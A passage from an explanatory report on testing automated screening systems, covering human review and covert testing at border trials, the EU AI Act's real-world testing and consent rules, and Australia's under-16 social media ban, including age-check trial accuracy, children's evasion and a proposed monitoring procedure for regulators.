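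Human review protects people only if the reviewer forms an independent judgement. Evaluators can check this by having officers record a decision before they see the machine's output and letting them revise it afterwards. If officers almost never change their decisions, the machine adds nothing in practice, while if they always adopt its result, the human review is a formality. Evaluators could also hide the output from officers in a random half of cases to measure how much it affects searches and refusals. At Nogales, officers interviewed applicants before sending them to the kiosk, which could have provided a before-and-after comparison, but the report does not record how often a flag changed an officer's mind.

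Covert tests raise a different consent problem. The testers have agreed to take part, but the checkpoint staff have not agreed to each test, and telling them in advance would spoil the result. The evaluators can tell staff that covert tests take place, then explain the individual tests after the whole round is over. If they debriefed each officer immediately, staff at the next checkpoint would hear about the test before the testers arrived. Managers also need to decide beforehand whether they will discipline officers who miss something, since staff who fear for their jobs may put more effort into spotting testers than smugglers.

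Debriefing is harder when evaluators have misled the public, as in a trial with a sham lie detector. Someone might have admitted to a false benefit claim because of a machine that was switched off. Promising in advance not to use such admissions would protect people, but it would also remove much of their reason to lie. An ethics committee would have to decide whether the trial was worthwhile, either with that promise or without it.

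### The EU's rules on real-world testing

EU law now limits such trials. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) distinguishes biometric gates, risk assessment and border monitoring, which are already in use, from lie and emotion detectors, which the EU funds research on. The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies lie detectors for border authorities as high-risk, along with most AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and exam monitoring.

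The EU AI Act's *Article 60* lets developers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market or into service, as long as they meet conditions that include the following:

- The developer submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and gets its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
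- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.
- People with suitable training and authority oversee the test.
- Staff can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions.
- The developer protects subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.

The article leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require. It makes developers liable for damage under existing liability law and requires them to report serious incidents. Authorities can inspect a trial without warning. A trial like the one at Nogales, where officers had no formal training, would probably not meet the condition on oversight.

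Developers must report a test's final outcome to the authority, but Article 60 does not require them to publish it. Tests for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the EU's database. The public might therefore learn no more about a future border trial than it did about iBorderCtrl's.

Developers cannot avoid these rules by describing a trial as development work. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but according to the text published by ETO, this exemption does not cover real-world testing. A separate exemption for systems built solely for scientific research may still leave room for dispute.

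#### Consent and the exception for law enforcement

*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires subjects to give free and informed consent before they take part, after receiving clear and concise information. This information must explain how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Subjects also get a dated copy of their consent.

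Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask the developer to delete their personal data. A smuggler could therefore agree to a lie detector test and withdraw after an awkward question. The ordinary border check would still apply, but the evaluators might lose the cases they most needed. They should at least count withdrawals and record when they happen, as far as the law allows.

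Article 60 exempts law enforcement from obtaining consent when asking for it would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the subjects, and the developer has to delete their personal data afterwards. Smugglers can therefore no longer refuse to take part, but they also face no consequences from the test. Read literally, the rule would bar customs officers from using a flag from the system under test as grounds for a search.

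The exception therefore suits a silent pilot, in which nobody acts on the output. Customs officers could probably still search a random sample of travellers under their ordinary powers, and the evaluators could compare the findings with the system's flags before deleting the data. That would measure detection among people who do not know about the system, but not among those trying to beat it. How far the exception extends at a border is also unclear. The Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences and lists migration and border control separately, so a search for drugs is more likely to qualify than a check on visa eligibility.

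#### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July and, according to Cooley, came into force on 27 July. It did not change the rules on consent or the exception for law enforcement. It extended Article 60, which already covered the Act's list of high-risk uses, to AI in certain regulated products. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for a further group of products. Neither change makes much difference to a border lie detector or a hiring test, because Article 60 already covered both.

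The amendments also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including border control and hiring. Articles 60 and 61 are in a chapter the postponement does not cover, and they took effect on 2 August 2026. The rules for testing a border lie detector on travellers therefore apply 16 months earlier than most of the standards the detector will have to meet.

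The testing rules in Article 60 probably already apply, because the article refers directly to the list of uses and the legislators did not postpone it. But Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, so a developer might argue that the testing rules do not bind anyone until December 2027. A developer planning a trial before then would be safer getting approval and consent than relying on that argument.

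## Tracking results after launch: age checks in Australia

A six-month trial on consenting subjects ends before most people have much reason to beat the system. Researchers can see how people adapt only after launch, and Australia now has a year of such evidence. Its government paid for a large trial of online age checks, whose results were published in August 2025. A law that came into force on 10 December 2025 requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from opening or keeping accounts.

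Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts face large fines, but children and their parents face no penalty. An evader is a child under 16 who tries to get or keep an account. Such a child has a lot to gain by passing the age check, loses at most the account by failing, and can try again the same evening. *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？* (柳, 2026), a Chinese account of the ban's first year, describes a 14-year-old in Sydney who made videos about catching and cooking fish until he lost his YouTube channel. It also describes a boy a few weeks short of 13 who had recently managed to open a Facebook account.

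### What the 2025 trial tested

The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British body that ran the trial, examined products from 48 vendors. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) opens by concluding that age checks can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively" and that no substantial technological limitation prevents them.

The school pupils and "mystery shoppers" who tried the products had no stake in passing, so the results mainly show how the products perform with cooperative users.

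Document checks did well in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* (2025), which reports on 328 mystery shoppers. The systems wrongly passed 2.95% of under-age users and wrongly refused 3.07% of eligible ones. The text gives these rates for the tested systems in general, but a summary panel gives them for the best performers. One vendor's product refused up to half of the 18- and 19-year-olds at a gate for over-18s.

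The trial gave much less scrutiny to *age inference*, which guesses a user's age from facts such as school year, email address or online behaviour. According to Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025), the evaluators read vendors' documents and websites, interviewed vendors, and assessed accuracy "as claimed". The actual accuracy of inference matters because platforms can use it to look for children among their existing users without asking anyone for a selfie.

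### How often the face estimates were wrong

Face estimation is the method a child can most easily try to fool, because it needs only a camera and the child's own face. Early press reports said that it came within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases. The final figures, in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), show lower accuracy. The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, but across the six products tested at an over-16 age gate, the average error for 14-year-olds was 2.9 years. If 85% of those estimates had been within 18 months, the other 15% would have had to be wrong by an average of at least about 11 years.

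The table shows what these errors did at the gate. (The trial calls a child who gets through a "false positive". In the terms used here, that is a miss.)

| True age | Wrongly passed as 16 or over | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | – |
| 13 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 73% | – |
| 16 | – | 14% |
| 17 | – | 9% |
| 18 | – | 2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the estimates for 15-year-olds would have let them in, even though these pupils were not trying to look older. The averages also leave out two products whose consistently poor results the Scheme said were "unfairly skewing the results". The refusal rates are less certain, because the accompanying text gives 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds.

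The software seems to have overestimated young teenagers' ages. If the estimates for 15-year-olds followed a bell curve with the published standard deviation of 2.9 years, a 73% pass rate implies that their average estimated age was nearly 18. The same calculation gives an average of about 19 for 16-year-olds. A platform could admit only people whose estimated age is at least 18, but on these assumptions it would still pass about 47% of 15-year-olds and would refuse about 35% of 16-year-olds.

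The Scheme responds that nobody should use face estimation this way. It says that expecting an exact age limit from a method with a known margin of error is "a fundamental misunderstanding". It recommends a *buffer*, a range of estimated ages in which the platform asks for other proof. For a limit of 16, wrong passes become rare only at estimated ages of 19 or 20, and wrong refusals only at 12 or 13. The buffer therefore covers almost every teenager, and many 16-year-olds have no driving licence or passport to show.

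### Disputes over bias and scope

The Scheme concluded that the face systems treated people of different skin tones acceptably. The average error was 2.55 years for the lightest group, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. The Scheme judged these figures by borrowing the *four-fifths rule*, which US regulators devised to compare how often employers select applicants from different groups. Each group's error had to be between 80% and 125% of the average, and all three passed.

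A stricter criterion could have led to a different conclusion, since the error for the darkest group was 18% higher than for the lightest. An industry standard for age checks mentions a limit of 1%, but the Scheme found the wording too unclear to apply. The trial's methods volume, Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B* (2025), treats a gap of more than 4% in wrong passes as "High Bias". Average error also doesn't show whether software guesses too old or too young. Overestimating a group's ages lets in more of its children, while underestimating them shuts out more people who are old enough.

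The main volume reports that the trial found no substantial difference in outcomes for Indigenous Australians, but the volume on face estimation states that the subgroup samples were too small.

The Scheme acknowledged that the trial was a snapshot and that it did not rank products or check whether they complied with the law. Its independence is more open to question, because its business is auditing age-check companies and it had already audited several of the vendors. It also published each vendor's test report only after the vendor had agreed to it. An ethics committee and an impartiality panel oversaw conflicts of interest. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, praised the evaluation plan, but his published statement predates the results.

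Members of the trial's advisory board also worried that it would not test advanced attacks enough, and the team added more realistic scenarios. Testers tried to evade the checks by holding up photographs instead of live faces, wearing hats and glasses, and submitting blurred or altered images. The volume on face estimation describes the systems as robust against known tricks, but its chapter on spoofing lists each vendor's defences and certificates without giving the share of attacks that each product stopped. One vendor, Rigr AI, left protection against fake images to the platform that bought its software.

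The trial tested vendors' products, not how platforms would use them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, provided documents and gave interviews. Someone still had to decide when a user would face a check, how old they would have to look to pass and what would happen if they failed. Those decisions turned out to matter at least as much as the software.

### What happened after the ban

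In January 2026 the government released the first official figure, announcing that platforms had closed more than 4.7 million accounts within about a week of the ban. Meta later published its own count, which iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* also covers. 柳 reports that the company closed 1.059 million Instagram accounts and 477,000 Facebook accounts between 4 December 2025 and 30 November 2026.

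These totals cannot give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many under-age accounts the platforms missed. A child with three accounts counts three times, and an adult whose account Meta closed by mistake counts as a success. Meta's total more than doubled after the end of June. That could mean the company had become better at finding children, or that children kept opening new accounts for it to close.

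Surveys give a better idea of how many children still had access. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 10- to 15-year-olds just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. In the second survey, 81.5% of the 803 children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

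The regulator blamed weak age verification for letting most under-16s keep their accounts, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reports a British study's finding that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still on social media three months into the ban. It also quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that the ban was too easy to avoid. Carey's *Age-verification flaws undermine Australia's social media ban for under-16s* (2026) also links continued use to flaws in the checks.

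Later results were no better. Researchers at James Cook University and Deakin University surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily social media use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. Both groups were small, and a lot besides the law could have changed between the surveys.

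All these surveys count a child as having access if they get onto any one platform, so a survey can find that 80% of children have access even if each platform misses far fewer. For example, if a child tries all ten restricted platforms and each one independently keeps out 84% of children, the chance of getting onto at least one is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. The difference is likely smaller in practice, because a trick that works on one platform often works on another, and few children want all ten.

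### Why so many children still had access

The right remedy depends on whether a child stays on social media because software misjudged their age, because they fooled it, because no check took place, or because they did not need an account of their own.

#### Checks that never happened

In the July survey, only 60 of the 136 teenagers said that any platform had asked them to verify their age. Even if all 60 were among the 105 with an account, the other 45 had one without facing a check. Going by these answers, at least 43% of the teenagers with an account had not beaten any age-check software. The true share could be higher, because some of the 60 may have faced a check on one platform and kept an account on another. It could also be lower if some teenagers forgot a request or didn't recognise it as one.

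Meta told the 2025 trial that it typically used face estimation when someone tried to change their date of birth, so a child who typed a false date when first signing up would not trigger that check. Snap said that it used estimates at points such as account creation. Both descriptions date from before the ban, and the companies may have changed their systems since. But the title of Kaye (2026), *'You can just lie about your age'*, suggests that lying about one's age was still a familiar method a year after the trial.

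#### Use without an account

The regulator's survey found that 81.5% of children used a restricted platform but only 42.1% had an account. At least 39% of children therefore used one without their own account, which is nearly half of those still on the platforms. Some may have watched YouTube without signing in, and others may have borrowed a parent's or older sibling's account.

The law covers under-16s' accounts, so a child who watches videos without signing in has not evaded it, and even a perfect face check at sign-up would not affect them. A borrowed account is harder to deal with, because the person who passed the check was an adult. Children can also move to services outside the ban, or use software that makes their phone appear to be abroad.

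#### Mistaken estimates and gaming

The trial's school results show how often face estimates fail when nobody is trying to fool them. There is little comparable evidence on how often they fail when people do try, and surveys are a poor way to get it. A 15-year-old who puts on make-up and passes does not know whether the make-up helped, since most 15-year-olds in the trial would have passed without it.

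The face systems wrongly passed 38% of 13-year-olds. If each attempt were independent, a 13-year-old who tried three times would have about a 76% chance of passing at least once. The true figure is probably lower because the face is the same each time, but a child can change the lighting, the angle or the phone. A platform that allows unlimited attempts therefore gives a patient child an advantage that children in the school tests did not have.

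A rough calculation shows how missing checks and wrong estimates combine. Let *t* be the share of under-age users who face a check and *m* the share of them whom it wrongly passes. The share who get an account is

(1 − *t*) + *tm*.

Take 44% for *t*, from the July survey, and 73% for *m*, from the trial's results for 15-year-olds.

| | Existing face estimates | Perfect face estimates |
|---|---|---|
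| 44% of users face a check | 88% get through | 56% get through |
| Every user faces a check | 73% get through | None get through |

Perfect software would still let in more than half of these children if the platform did not change when it used the software. Checking everyone with the existing software would help even less. The calculation treats 44% as the rate on a single platform, but it is the share of children whom at least one platform had asked for an age check, so the rate on each platform was probably lower.

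The results since December 2025 are therefore not evidence that the trial's measurements of the software's accuracy were wrong. Much of the continued use involved no face estimate, and the trial's published results already included high miss rates for 14- and 15-year-olds. It would be a mistake to read the trial's favourable headline as a forecast of how many children the ban would keep off social media.

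The platforms also had a stake in the outcome, because a platform that checks ages thoroughly loses users. Vendors in the trial, by contrast, wanted their products to look accurate. CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that the government has accused the large platforms of complying slowly to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. Whether or not that is true, a trial run by people who want a check to work may not predict how well it works when a company that opposed the law runs it.

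### How compliance changed over time

Researchers at the University of Chicago followed under-age users after the ban and reported that about a quarter complied in the first few months, but only 6% did by the middle of 2026. A single survey in January would have missed most of that decline.

Children may have learned which methods worked and told their friends. But some may have come back because their friends had never left, and others may have opened a new account after losing the old one and found that nobody checked it. In the July survey, at least 26 of the 57 teenagers who had lost an account also kept or created another, since only 31 of the 136 had no account. A falling compliance rate shows that a policy is losing its effect, but not whether the cause is better evasion or weaker enforcement.

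The surveys also covered different ages. The regulator surveyed children from the age of 10, many of whom may never have wanted an account, while the July survey covered only 14- and 15-year-olds. The difference between the 42% with an account in March and April and the 77% in July is therefore not a trend. A study that follows the same children has a different problem, because some turn 16 and are then entitled to an account.

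### Whether a partial reduction is worthwhile

Defenders of the ban reply that a law can do good without stopping everyone. The Australian government compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Many teenagers drink despite those limits, but few people conclude that shops should sell them alcohol. A legal limit can delay the first drink and make it easier for parents to say no.

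The regulator's survey gives this argument some support. The share of children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, so about one in five of those who would have had an account no longer did. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. If the children who left were among those social media harmed most, the benefit could be large.

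The children who are easiest to keep off social media are probably those least attached to it, while those who spend hours on it each day have the most reason to find a way back. The unchanged daily use in the July survey fits this, although that survey was too small to rule out a modest reduction. A child also gains less from leaving if everyone else stays, so a ban that most children ignore may bring less benefit than the share of children who comply would suggest.

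Evasion can also leave a child worse off. The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026) takes its title from one user's apparent change of age. A platform that classifies a 15-year-old as 53 has no reason to apply its teenage limits on messages and content. A fair assessment would subtract that harm, and the harm to 16-year-olds whom the software wrongly refuses, from the benefit to children who left.

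The government has not treated the first year's results as good enough. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* that the government wanted tougher enforcement. By the law's first anniversary, further reforms were on the way. The law's future also depends on the High Court, which began hearing challenges to it in November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

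### A monitoring procedure

The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" but sets no maximum miss rate, and the trial left policymakers to decide how much accuracy was enough. Supporters can therefore call the 42% progress while critics call it failure. A regulator could avoid this by publishing a limit before launch, along with how it will measure performance and what will happen if a platform exceeds the limit.

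Regular covert tests would provide the quickest warning. Each month, the regulator could make 100 attempts on each platform, divided equally among five methods, such as a false birth date, a borrowed face, an edited video, a foreign internet address and a new account after a closure. The regulator should run these tests itself, since US airports got better results when their own local staff tested them. Adults can do much of the testing. For example, an adult can enter a false birth date and then behave online like a 13-year-old for several weeks to see whether the platform ever asks for proof of age. Only the face check needs real children, who would take part under supervision and with their parents' consent.

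For each attempt, the testers should record the date, platform, method and outcome. The platform may have run no check, run one and passed the tester, refused the tester, or opened the account and closed it later. The regulator could then tell whether a check is failing or seldom being run.

The alarm level has to allow for chance. Suppose a platform misses 10% of attempts at launch, and the regulator investigates whenever at least 18 of the month's 100 attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and the miss rate is still 10%, chance alone triggers an investigation in about 1% of months. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, the test raises the alarm 73% of the time in the first month and 93% of the time within two months. If it has risen to 25%, the test raises the alarm 96% of the time in the first month.

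Each method also needs its own alarm. If the miss rate for edited videos jumps from 10% to 60% and the other four methods stay at 10%, the overall rate in a test split equally among the five is still only 20%. But children will switch to edited videos, so the miss rate among real evaders could approach 60%. With 20 attempts per method each month, an alarm set at six misses would almost certainly catch the jump in the first month. Across all five methods, it would also produce a false alarm about every year and a half, so the first response should be to repeat the test.

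Covert tests cover only methods that the regulator has thought of. Every three months, the regulator could also require each platform to ask a random sample of account holders listed as 16 or over for stronger proof of age. If 3% of 1,000 sampled accounts belonged to children, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. Some adults would refuse to send a document, so the regulator should report refusals separately and not count them all as children. Drawing a new sample each time would spread the burden and keep people from learning what to expect.

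An account audit would not find children who borrow a parent's login or have moved to another service. A household survey could find them if it asked about use as well as accounts and sampled new children of the same ages in each round.

The published limit should cover both kinds of error. For example, a platform might have to act if more than 20% of covert attempts succeeded two months in a row, or if it refused more than 5% of eligible 16- and 17-year-olds. If the records show that most of the successful testers never faced a check, the platform should run checks more often. If they faced one and passed, it could ask for a second form of proof, limit repeated attempts or replace the software. If it still exceeded either limit after an agreed number of months, it would have to withdraw the check and use another method.
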